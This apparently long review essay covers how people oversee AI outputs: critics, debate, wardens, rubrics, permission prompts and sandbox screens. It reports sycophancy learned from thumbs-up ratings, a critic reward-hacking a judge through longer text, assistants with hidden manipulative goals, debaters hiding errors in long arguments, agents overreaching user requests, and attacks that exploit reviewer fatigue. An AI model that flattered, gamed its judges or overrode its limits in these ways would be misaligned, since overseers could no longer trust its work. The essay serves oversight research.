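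According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined changes involving user feedback, the model's memory of earlier conversations and more recent data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

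A thumbs-down is often a good cue because it usually means something went wrong. But users can give an answer a thumbs-up because it agrees with them, as some raters do in preference data. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user praised for a bad plan can rate the answer immediately but learns only later how the plan turns out.

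Before release, OpenAI ran the new version on sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. A small number of users who were given it in a comparison with the existing version also seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was "slightly off", and some were concerned about its tone and style. None explicitly reported sycophancy, a risk the company had discussed before, and no test required for release measured it. OpenAI launched the version because of the positive signals from users.

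The comparison with users was a weak safeguard. In such comparisons, OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, and the update had trained the model to earn those ratings. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model will score well in both training and the comparison. The testers' impressions were vaguer but didn't depend on these ratings.

This case shows that a large developer can release a model that was trained partly on users' approval and got worse in ways that approval didn't reveal. It doesn't show how much the thumbs ratings contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no experiment removing one change at a time. OpenAI also described its explanation as an early assessment. Training that rewards flattering answers is enough to explain the flattery, and neither account mentions any sign that the model reasoned about its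 raters or meant to deceive them.

One case is also not enough to estimate how often this happens. OpenAI withdrew one of the five major updates it had made to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT in about a year. Users and journalists notice crude flattery quickly, but a model that was slightly too agreeable might have stayed in use.

OpenAI said that it would revise how it used feedback, giving much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It later added that it would make sycophancy tests part of its release process and let some users try new versions early and comment on them directly. Problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could now block a release based on testers' judgement alone, even when user comparisons looked good. That rule would have given the testers' unease more weight in April. It could also delay good updates if testers often feel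 uneasy about harmless ones, and OpenAI did not report how often testers' unease had proved right before.

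## Aids to judgement: trials with evaluators

OpenAI's new rule gives testers' doubts more weight but doesn't make anyone better at judging. Researchers have tried to improve the judging itself, usually by having another model help the evaluator. Methods that let people judge work they could not check alone are called scalable oversight. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes the idea as reducing hard problems to easier ones that people can judge reliably. For example, someone who can't tell whether a program is secure may be able to tell whether one line has the fault that a critic describes.

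Evaluators who have aids to judgement still use shortcuts, but different ones. For example, a reviewer who reads a critic's list of faults instead of skimming the code depends on that list.

### Critiques that point to faults

A critic is a model that reads an answer and lists what is wrong with it. Reviewers who would otherwise skim the answer and hope to notice serious problems can check the critic's specific claims instead. But they may also start to treat a short list of problems as a sign of good work.

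McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained such a critic at OpenAI. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one, so the researchers knew what a good review should find. Contractors who reviewed such code by hand had a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes per review, but the critic caught substantially more of the planted bugs than they did. On code with ChatGPT's own errors, contractors preferred the critic's reviews to human ones in 63% of cases.

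The critic also reported nonexistent bugs more often than people did. Contractors who started from its critique mainly filtered it, often deleting comments but less often adding any. Their reviews were fuller than those of contractors working alone but no fuller than the critic's, and they contained fewer invented bugs than the critic's.

When most work is sound, many of a critic's flags can be false alarms, so reviewers need to check them. Suppose 10 of 100 patches are faulty, and a critic flags 8 of those and 18 of the 90 sound ones. Only 31% of the flagged patches are faulty, so a reviewer who rejects them all will mostly reject good work. A reviewer who checks the 26 flagged patches properly can catch 8 of the 10 faulty ones with about a quarter of the effort of checking all 100, but will miss the other two if they accept the unflagged patches unchecked.

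OpenAI also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless. Where the critic reported a problem, people who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who saw no critique rated "flawless" answers that low only 6% of the time. The critic probably found real faults that the first raters had missed, but the comparison makes it look better than it is, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had picked out and some people may have lowered their ratings because the critique was persuasive.

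McAleese and colleagues assumed, but didn't test, that catching more bugs would lead to better-trained models. They also warned that critics might add their own consistent biases to the labels. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested the training step at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using a weaker model instead of a person as the judge. They trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it when the judge accepted its solution. In one version, the same model also played a critic and was rewarded in that role when the judge rejected the solution.

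Without the critic, the reward kept rising while the judge's verdicts tracked correctness less and less, and accuracy eventually fell. The judge stayed reliable for much longer with the critic. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a model trained directly on correct answers.

The critic needed a word limit, though. In preliminary runs without one, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's bias towards length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but also removed explanations that might have helped the judge. Kenton and colleagues think players trained this way will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. Human raters also tend to favour longer text, so a critic trained on their verdicts might learn to exploit that bias too.

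### A warning during the conversation

A second model can also comment while a person is still talking to the first. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Wardens* with 120 people, who each made four decisions with an AI assistant's help. They chose whom to hire, which fund to invest in, which business strategy to present, and how much file access to give a coding agent. In two of the four decisions, the assistant had a hidden goal, such as selling the fund with the high broker fee. Half of the participants had a warden, a weaker model that read the conversation and sent them private advice when it suspected manipulation, but could not block anything.

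The manipulative assistants succeeded 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one. Their success rate fell by 45 percentage points in the investment task, 39 in file access and 38 in business strategy, but only 19 in hiring, where the difference could be due to chance. When the assistants were honest, the warden made people 8.6 percentage points less likely to reach the right decision. In the hiring task, it often misclassified honest discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering.

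A person with a warden no longer has to trust an assistant because it sounds helpful, but may come to distrust it whenever the warden speaks. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how common manipulation is. Let *p* be the share of conversations with a manipulative assistant. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the warden does more good than harm when

$$35.0 \times p > 8.6 \times (1 - p)$$

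which requires *p* to be above about 20%. It was 50% in the experiment. If only one conversation in 100 were manipulative, then in 1,000 conversations the warden would prevent 3 or 4 manipulated decisions and spoil about 85 good ones. It would still be worth having if a manipulated decision did more than about 24 times as much harm as a spoiled one, which is plausible for access to a home directory but not for most purchases. Some of the "spoiled" decisions were also harmless. In the file task, people who refused an honest request typically offered something narrower, such as uploading the one file the agent needed.

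The experiment doesn't show why the warden worked. People may have responded to its specific advice, to getting any alert at all, or to knowing that something was watching. Wachowiak and colleagues also ran simulations in which a model made the decisions. Telling that model to be sceptical worked nearly as well as some wardens, but no human group received a plain warning like that. In the same simulations, a warden no more capable than the model it advised cut manipulation from 34.7% to 13.5%, and one as capable as the manipulator cut it to 10.8%. If that holds for people, a warden can help without being as capable as the manipulator.

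### Debate between two models

In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this method in 2018, hoping that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose. The judge can compare two cases instead of accepting one because it sounds complete, but may still pick the model that argues more persuasively, even if its answer is wrong.

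*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the mixed early results on debate. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. According to Kenton and colleagues, this was true with strong human debaters but not with GPT-4. Akbir Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges in the same setting, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further. Without a hidden text, judges who see a debate have not consistently done better than judges who simply answer the question.

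Two later trials recorded people's verdicts before and after they received help. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19, half with mainstream views and half sceptical of the scientific consensus. Carro and colleagues asked people about little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life, and chose participants so that about half began with a false general belief. Both trials compared debate with a single adviser that argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong about half the time.

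| Trial | Help | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In the COVID-19 trial, debate helped mainly by keeping correct verdicts from becoming wrong. Among people with mainstream views, a right verdict became wrong in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with the single adviser. Among sceptics, debate and the single adviser didn't differ clearly.

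But ordinary assistants are right more than half of the time. In Rahman and colleagues' data, people ended up right in about 84% of the sessions where the adviser argued for the truth and 37% of those where it argued against it. With an adviser that is right in a share *q* of cases, their accuracy would be

$$0.84q + 0.37(1 - q)$$

This reaches debate's 70.1% when *q* is about 0.70. If people reacted the same way to a more reliable adviser, they would do as well with one that was right 70% of the time as with a debate. Debate's advantage therefore depends on the adviser being unreliable, or on nobody knowing how reliable it is. The second condition may well hold for the advanced systems that scalable oversight is meant for.

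The improvement in Carro and colleagues' trial is statistically significant but hard to interpret. The debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of the rise could come from people dropping bad first guesses. Its final score of 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing, because the group had only about 92 people, judging by the reported percentages. Two other groups who read debates before discussing them also improved, by 11 and 4 points, but neither gain was significant. Together, the results favour a modest benefit.

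Rhetoric can cancel out a benefit of that size. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read one debate in which two models accused different suspects in a detective story. In most debates, the researchers had one side's later speeches rewritten to use jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or anchoring (relying on information the judge saw early). The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the rewritten side, whether that side was right or wrong. The sample was too small to show which technique worked. Ordinary rhetoric may have less effect, because the researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges.

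People were right 63% of the time when the side with the true culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not be the cause of this large gap, because there were only four stories and the order never changed within a story. The gap could also have appeared because the two stories in which the true side spoke second were harder.

The researchers did not train the debaters on the judges' verdicts in any of these human trials. Such training could make them better at exposing lies, as Khan and colleagues' result suggests, or better at exploiting the judge, as Kenton and colleagues' critic did.

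### Flaws that nobody can locate

Even a judge who ignores rhetoric can be misled if neither debater can find the flaw. In human debates that OpenAI ran in 2020, dishonest debaters could win with ambiguous language or long arguments whose errors were hard to find. UK AISI calls the second strategy the obfuscated arguments problem.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes how a dishonest debater can hide an error. The debater splits a question into many smaller ones and answers all but one correctly. Both debaters know that there is an error, but finding it would take an infeasible amount of computation. If the argument has 100 steps, the honest debater can only challenge one at random, and 99 times out of 100 the judge will examine a sound step and conclude that the objection failed. A judge who uses the shortcut of treating an argument that survives a challenge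 as probably right will then usually side with the dishonest debater.

The proposed remedy has the second debater estimate how likely each answer to the smaller questions is to be right, instead of solving those questions. Someone who can't tell which of 100 steps is wrong can honestly give each one a 99% chance of being right. If the steps were independent, all 100 would be right only about 37% of the time, so a conclusion that needs every step would look doubtful even though no single step does. The actual protocol is more complicated, with several rounds and rewards in each, and its guarantees are mathematical. UK AISI lists a test with human participants among the work still to be done.

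*Cognitive Science* also mentions cross-examination, an earlier remedy for ambiguous language. A debater can question a copy of its opponent from earlier in the debate, which doesn't know where the argument is heading and so can't adjust its definitions to fit. This suits models better than people, because nobody can return a human debater to an earlier state of mind.

### Answers trained to be easy to check

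A developer can also train the model itself to write answers that people can follow. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) found that when a model is trained only to solve grade-school mathematics problems correctly, its solutions can become harder to check. It proposed training the model against a smaller one that checks its solutions. The larger model sometimes had to write a wrong solution that would pass, so the checker learned to look for errors.

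As this training went on, people with limited time became better at checking honest solutions but worse at judging solutions written to deceive. When an answer is legible, reviewers don't have to trust reasoning that is too long to read, but they may take the shortcut Nguyen warned about and treat a feeling of clarity as a sign of truth. The method is therefore safest when the developer knows whether the model writes honest or deceptive solutions.

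Some loss of accuracy can be worth accepting if reviewers catch more of the errors. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and reviewers catch 20% of its errors, while a more legible model is right 85% of the time and reviewers catch 60%. Reviewers would approve 8 wrong answers per 100 from the first model and 6 per 100 from the second.

Later work has mostly measured legibility instead of training models for it. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) asked people to rate four versions of a model's reasoning. The raters found summaries and after-the-fact explanations easier to understand than the raw reasoning of DeepSeek's R1. But the ratings measured ease of understanding, and a summary can be easy to follow because it leaves out the step that went wrong.

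*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a more demanding measure. It gives a weaker model the first part of a stronger model's reasoning and tests whether the weaker model can continue it successfully. Smooth wording alone is less likely to pass this test, but a weaker model may struggle with different things than a person does.

### Judging before the AI's verdict appears

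An evaluator who sees an AI's verdict first may accept it to save effort, or look only for reasons to agree. Software can prevent this by hiding the verdict until the person has entered their own. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 study by Zana Buçinca and others as evidence that forcing people to think in this way can reduce overreliance. It also notes that overreliance is often a reasonable way to save effort. A person who has already had to form a view can no longer save that effort by deferring to the AI, but may be tempted to defend their first answer.

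Later trials show that recording a first judgement gives evaluators only limited protection. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, everyone recorded a verdict before the conversation. People still ended up wrong in about 51% of sessions when the single adviser argued against a correct verdict, and they moved to the right verdict in about 75% of sessions when it argued against a wrong one. Because everyone recorded a verdict first, the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without that step.

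A first judgement is also useful as a record. In Schroeder and colleagues' labelling experiment, the model was scored against labels that its own suggestions had influenced. Labels entered before the suggestions appear are free of that influence, though the final labels may not be. A developer can compare the first and final labels to see how often people change their minds, and check a sample of the changes.

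### Showing evidence or showing a verdict

Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, looked for ways to combine human raters with an AI rater that is better than they are on average. The task was to decide whether individual sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. The AI rater searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about it and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that gave the most common verdict.

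On 1,918 sentences, the AI rater was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for a majority vote among several people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Using the majority vote for those sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it was among the best performers on these same sentences, so the gain might be slightly smaller on another set.

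Next, they gave people different parts of the AI rater's work. The table shows how often individual raters were right on the low-confidence sentences.

| Shown to the rater | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with nothing |

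People who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning tended to follow them whether the AI was right or wrong, so their overall accuracy didn't clearly improve. Evidence alone helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. A quotation lets raters judge for themselves instead of mainly accepting a verdict. The researchers also showed some people two opposing versions of the AI's reasoning, much like a one-round debate. This neither helped when the AI was right nor hurt when it was wrong, similar to what Recchia and colleagues found when they showed people both sides.

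When raters had evidence, their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the low-confidence sentences, which raised the combined system's accuracy to 91.3%. Raters who rely on evidence may still assume that the AI has quoted the right pages. Training a model on their approval would encourage it to select quotations that support whatever it had written, but this experiment involved no such training.

Splitting the work by confidence also leaves the AI's confident errors uncorrected. Jain and colleagues' figures imply that the AI made about 236 errors, about 125 of them in sentences where it was confident. The combined system keeps the AI's verdict on those sentences, so these errors make up roughly three quarters of those remaining in the best version. Better help for raters can't reduce them. That would take a better AI rater or a different choice of which cases reach a person.

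The benefit of evidence also faded in a later round, with more practised raters from the same pool. Individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. Evidence no longer made a detectable difference on the low-confidence sentences, and showing everything, including the verdict and the AI's confidence, made people less accurate than having no help. Dividing the sentences by confidence still worked, reaching 90.3% accuracy. A company that tests an aid only once, on new raters, may therefore keep using it after it has stopped helping.

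### Rubrics and decision trees

The aids described so far come from a model, but an organisation can also write a rubric, a list of criteria that evaluators score separately. It is a better shortcut than the overall impression it replaces, which seems to have swayed the factuality ratings in Hosking and colleagues' experiment.

Most rubrics add up the scores, like tallying, so good style can make up for a false result. Suppose a rubric has five criteria, each scored from 1 to 5. A well-written summary with a false main finding might get 1 for accuracy and 5 for everything else, or 21 points. A plain but correct summary with 5 for accuracy and 3 for everything else gets 17. A fast-and-frugal tree prevents this, because one bad answer can settle the matter. For an AI agent's summary of its own experiment, a tree might look like this:

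1. Open the results file. Does it contain the main number in the summary? If not, reject the summary. If so, go on.
2. Compare the summary with the log of runs. Does it mention every run, including failed and repeated ones? If not, send it back. If so, go on.
3. Does the main result hold in a fresh run that the agent did not choose? If so, accept the summary. If not, or if nobody has done one, give it a full review.

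Asking the second question would have stopped both write-ups that Epoch AI examined, since neither fully reported its repeated runs. All three questions require the reviewer to check something other than the agent's prose, so they are harder to satisfy by writing well. They can still miss other problems, such as an honestly reported experiment that answers the wrong question.

If each of the three questions stops half of the bad summaries that reach it and 5% of the good ones, and the errors are independent, the tree lets through about 12 of 100 bad summaries and stops about 14 of 100 good ones. More bad summaries will get through if the same ones tend to pass all three questions. An organisation would have to measure these rates on summaries that experts have fully checked.

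No published trial seems to have tested such a tree on AI outputs, so the support is indirect. The heart attack tree shows that a few well-chosen questions, fitted to known outcomes, can classify cases accurately. Liu and colleagues cite research on court judges in which checklists and similar aids made decisions more consistent, although consistent decisions can still be wrong. Among people in their own detective experiment who gave a reason for their verdict, those who cited physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. A question that directs everyone to the physical evidence might therefore help, but the people who cited it unprompted may have been better judges anyway. Liu and colleagues propose rubrics for debate judges but do not test them.

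McAleese and colleagues found that contractors agreed more often about which critique was better when they had a description of a known bug to look for. This suggests that specific questions produce more consistent judgements than general ones, at least when someone already knows what to ask.

If developers train a model on verdicts from a rubric or decision tree, the model can learn to satisfy the written questions and neglect qualities they don't cover. An organisation can slow this by checking some outputs against questions it doesn't use in training.

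### Time, confidence and pooled ratings

UK AISI's agenda lists several open questions about raters. One is whether giving them more time helps or hurts training, since slower raters produce fewer judgements. The agenda suggests that raters should spend the most time on cases of middling difficulty and decide very easy and very hard ones quickly, because more thought is unlikely to improve those judgements. Nobody knows whether people judging AI outputs divide their time this way.

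Another question in the agenda is whether developers could improve alignment by giving more weight to confident ratings, or to raters whose confidence usually matches their accuracy. Carro and colleagues' results are somewhat encouraging. After reading a debate about a claim, people judged it correctly 61.3% of the time overall, and 75.0% of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. Only about 28% of judgements met that threshold, so a developer who kept just those would have more accurate labels but far fewer of them, and probably mostly for easier questions. A model can also influence raters' confidence, as Steyvers and colleagues found with longer explanations.

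Pooling several raters' verdicts often helps, as majority voting did in Jain and colleagues' study. When Carro and colleagues regrouped their participants' verdicts into votes weighted by confidence, accuracy after the debate was 65.3%, the highest of any method they tried. Letting people discuss the debate before a final verdict did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

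Pooling can also make verdicts less accurate. If five people judge independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, their majority is right 68% of the time. If a misleading answer lowers each person's chance to 40%, the majority is right only 32% of the time. Similarly, Voudouris argues in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that juries for AI debates help when jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but can amplify biases that jurors share. Training on approval tends to produce outputs that exploit shared biases, because such outputs win over the most raters. The trials of pooling and confidence measured only how accurate the verdicts were. To answer UK AISI's questions, someone would have to train models on verdicts collected in these different ways and then check the models' work in full.

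## Spending limited attention: trials and models of review systems

Even with a good critic or rubric, one person can examine only so many outputs in a day, so an organisation has to decide which ones a person should see. Each prompt about a harmless command uses up attention that the reviewer may need later for a dangerous command.

### When more review catches less

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) modelled this problem for an agent's permission prompts. A screening model gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold go ahead automatically, and the rest go to a human reviewer. If the reviewer never makes a mistake, and a missed danger is treated as far worse than an unnecessary prompt, the best policy in Turan's test is to send almost everything to the reviewer.

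Turan then let the simulated reviewer tire. For the first *C* reviews, the reviewer catches every dangerous action. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points per review until it reaches 20%:

$$\text{chance at review } n = \max\big(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\, n - C)\big)$$

With *C* = 25, the chance is 60% at the 45th review and reaches its minimum at the 65th. Turan applied the model to 125 actions, 83 of which were labelled too risky to run without approval.

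| Reviews before tiring | Safest share to send to the reviewer | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The number of dangerous actions caught is the number sent to the reviewer multiplied by the reviewer's average chance of catching one. With *C* = 25 and dangerous actions spread evenly, the formula gives an average chance of 48.5% over 125 reviews and 64.5% over 80. Sending 80 actions therefore catches more than sending all 125 if the 80 include at least about three quarters of the dangerous ones. Picking 80 at random would include 64% of them on average, so the screen only has to do a little better than chance.

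Turan used a model rather than studying people, and the result follows from the assumed shape of the fatigue curve. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, whereas real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh. Two thirds of the simulated actions were dangerous, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary work.

In the model, an attacker could also exploit the reviewer's fatigue by making many harmless requests before a malicious one. When the screen sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless requests. When the screen sent 26%, the attack always failed until the attacker had made about 100 harmless requests. By about 250, it succeeded roughly 80% of the time in both cases.

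### A budget for 300 prompts

In Anthropic's test, testers refused 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% late in a session, while the automated check blocked 89%. To illustrate with these rates, suppose an agent makes 300 requests in a long day and 3 of them are dangerous. A screen could forward 20 requests to the user, including 89% of the dangerous ones, and let the other 280 go ahead.

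| Arrangement | Prompts the user sees | Dangerous actions stopped, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| User reviews everything and catches 5% | 300 | 0.15 |
| Screen forwards 20, user catches 17% | 20 | 0.45 |
| Screen forwards 20, user catches 60% | 20 | 1.60 |
| Screen blocks the 20 itself | 0 | 2.67 |

With the screen, a user with a 17% catch rate stops three times as many dangerous actions while seeing a fifteenth of the prompts. But about 2.55 of the 3 dangerous actions still go ahead, so cutting the number of prompts isn't enough. Either the screen must block some actions itself, or the review must improve. Yan's participants achieved a catch rate of about 60% with plainly worded prompts.

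If the screen blocks all 20 actions, it also stops about 17 harmless ones. A sensible compromise is to block the clearest cases and send the doubtful ones to the user. Any system that relies on the screen in this example can stop at most 2.67 dangerous actions on average, because the screen lets the rest through without review. Claude Code's automated check works somewhat differently. According to Anthropic, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user after a block, and the software returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

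### Deciding in advance: plans and rules

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* examined 21 agent products in April 2026. Of these, 15 prompted users to approve individual actions, 16 let them limit what the agent could reach, and 14 let them write rules. Writing a rule, setting a limit or approving a plan saves attention because one decision covers many cases.

Plan approval moves the judgement to before the work starts. The user knows what they want by then, but the agent hasn't yet met the obstacles that may lead it to improvise. A user can approve "clear out the old build files", and the command the agent runs to do it can still delete source code. The high rejection rate for plans in Claude Code suggests that users read them, but nobody reported whether they rejected the right ones, and Zheng and colleagues' participants accepted many plans that broke their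 own stated requirements. Permission prompts may also be a weak safeguard after a plan is approved, since Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave their agents more autonomy also approved more actions without close review.

Yan's trial of August 2026 directly compared setting rules in advance with supervising each action. In one group, 35 participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. The software then applied their rules to the same simulated day that another group supervised action by action.

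The rules blocked 40% of the actions that went beyond the user's request, compared with 60% for step-by-step approval. After adjustment, the gap was 20.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.1 to 32.1. Yan added some participants to the rules group after the random assignment had ended, but the gap was similar without them.

Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they had to make most decisions during the day. They approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the step-by-step group. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, people had approved 133 by hand, and 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

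This result counts against the idea that fewer prompts lead to better attention. The rules group saw about 11 prompts instead of 18 and was less careful with them. Part of the difference in approval rates may come from selection, because people who chose "never" didn't see the prompts that rule covered. But selection can't explain why the rules group blocked less overall, since that figure includes everything a "never" rule stopped. People may have felt that writing rules had already dealt with the risk, though Yan's data can't confirm this. Eighteen prompts may also be too few to tire anyone, so there may have been little fatigue for the rules to reduce.

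People write rules before they see the cases the rules will apply to, so a rule can turn out too strict or too lenient. The "never" rules blocked 11 actions that the task required. For private information, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". "Never" would have blocked nothing the task required, because every action involving private information in the simulated day was overreach, but participants couldn't have known that when they wrote the rule.

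### Prompts that show consequences

Another approach is to make each judgement easier. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (November 2026), a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name look normal. The experimental prompt repeats the user's restriction and states that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows.

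Eighty volunteers each used one of four kinds of prompt and made 12 decisions, half of them about malicious requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
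| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. Organising those facts reduced unsafe approvals by a further 7.9 points after adjustment, but this gain is uncertain because the interval ran from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Where a violation depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either the log or the consequence prompt.

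Consequence prompts work better but take more time. At 33 seconds each, 300 prompts would take about two and three quarter hours, while 20 would take 11 minutes, so they suit a system that has already screened out most requests. Half of the requests were malicious, which gave the volunteers reason to be suspicious. They would probably be less alert in ordinary use.

Reviewers now rely partly on the software that traces where each file came from. In a separate test with complete records, it detected 89% of violations. It detected 86% of violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 64% of these when some records were missing. A reviewer who trusts a clear summary may approve an action because the summary leaves out the one link that matters. No participant in this study saw a deliberately wrong summary, so the study doesn't measure how often people would notice one.

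The study also didn't test telling people whether an action can be undone. Yan suggests saving users' attention by prompting them only about actions that can't be undone, but this is so far only a proposal. A reversible action would go ahead after a short countdown unless the user cancelled it, and the user could still undo it later.

### Screening by effects

An automated screen that reads only the text of a command can miss harm in a script that the command runs, just as a person can. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a screen that first runs each command in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the working environment. Caper records which files the command changed, which secrets it read and whether it tried to connect to the network. A model then compares this record with the user's request. If the model blocks the command, Caper restores the sandbox to its earlier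 state and sends the agent the reason.

Of 682 tasks designed to lead agents into harm, 6.7% ended in harm with Caper, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% with six existing systems. Of 102 tasks where the harm was hidden inside a script or program, 7.8% ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 35.3% with the others. Caper wrongly blocked only one of 102 harmless versions of these tasks, which had the same request and command but ran a safe program. The researchers built the set of hidden-harm tasks themselves and ran every task once, so an independent test would be useful. Because the 682 tasks were all designed to lead to harm, the 6.7% rate is a poor guide to how often harm would occur in ordinary work.

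Caper moves the judgement to a model and the sandbox it relies on. Restoring the sandbox can't unsend an email, so Caper blocks outside network access, even though some tasks need it. A command can also plant something that does harm only at a later start-up. Caper's approver has instructions to look for this, but a trial run may not reveal it.

### Rare dangers and planted errors

People miss dangerous requests partly because of fatigue and partly because such requests are rare. Psychologists who study visual search have found that the rarer a target is, the more often people miss it when it appears, which they call the low-prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the trials, 16% when they appeared in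 a tenth, and 30% when they appeared in one trial in a hundred.

Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's breast screening service over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in one session, where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in normal work than in that session. The images were the same in both settings, so their difficulty can't explain the gap.

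Research on X-ray baggage screening suggests a mechanism. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people who search for rare targets look at fewer objects and decide sooner that nothing is there. They make fewer correct detections but also fewer false alarms, so part of the effect is that they become readier to answer "no". A user who has approved 200 harmless commands may similarly become readier to approve the next one, though reading a command differs from searching an image.

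If the effect does extend to permission prompts, a screen also helps by making dangerous requests a larger share of what the user sees, a benefit that Turan's model leaves out. In the example with 300 requests, the screen raises that share from 1% to about 13%.

An organisation can also raise the share artificially by planting errors it knows about. Adding 30 inert dangerous prompts to the 300 would bring the share to 10%, at the cost of 10% more reviewing. Trials in other fields give mixed results:

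- *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms.
- *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening, the established alternative.
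- *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) presents planted targets as a way to reduce misses, although it describes the effect as stubborn.

Planted errors are more clearly useful for measurement. An organisation knows the right answer to each one, so it can estimate its reviewers' catch rate, as Anthropic did with its swapped prompts. The estimate needs a fair number of planted errors, since the margin of error is up to about 18 percentage points either way with 30 of them and about 5 with 400. The estimate also covers only the kinds of error that were planted, and reviewers may learn to recognise planted errors that look artificial.

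### Checks kept out of training

A developer who trains a model on approval also has to keep the evaluators' cues valid. One way is to leave some checks out of the training signal. Training then doesn't reward the model for passing those checks in particular, so they can still show whether its work has improved. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, for example, the reward left out most of the tests. The full set showed that the programs had hardly become more correct, although people approved more of them.

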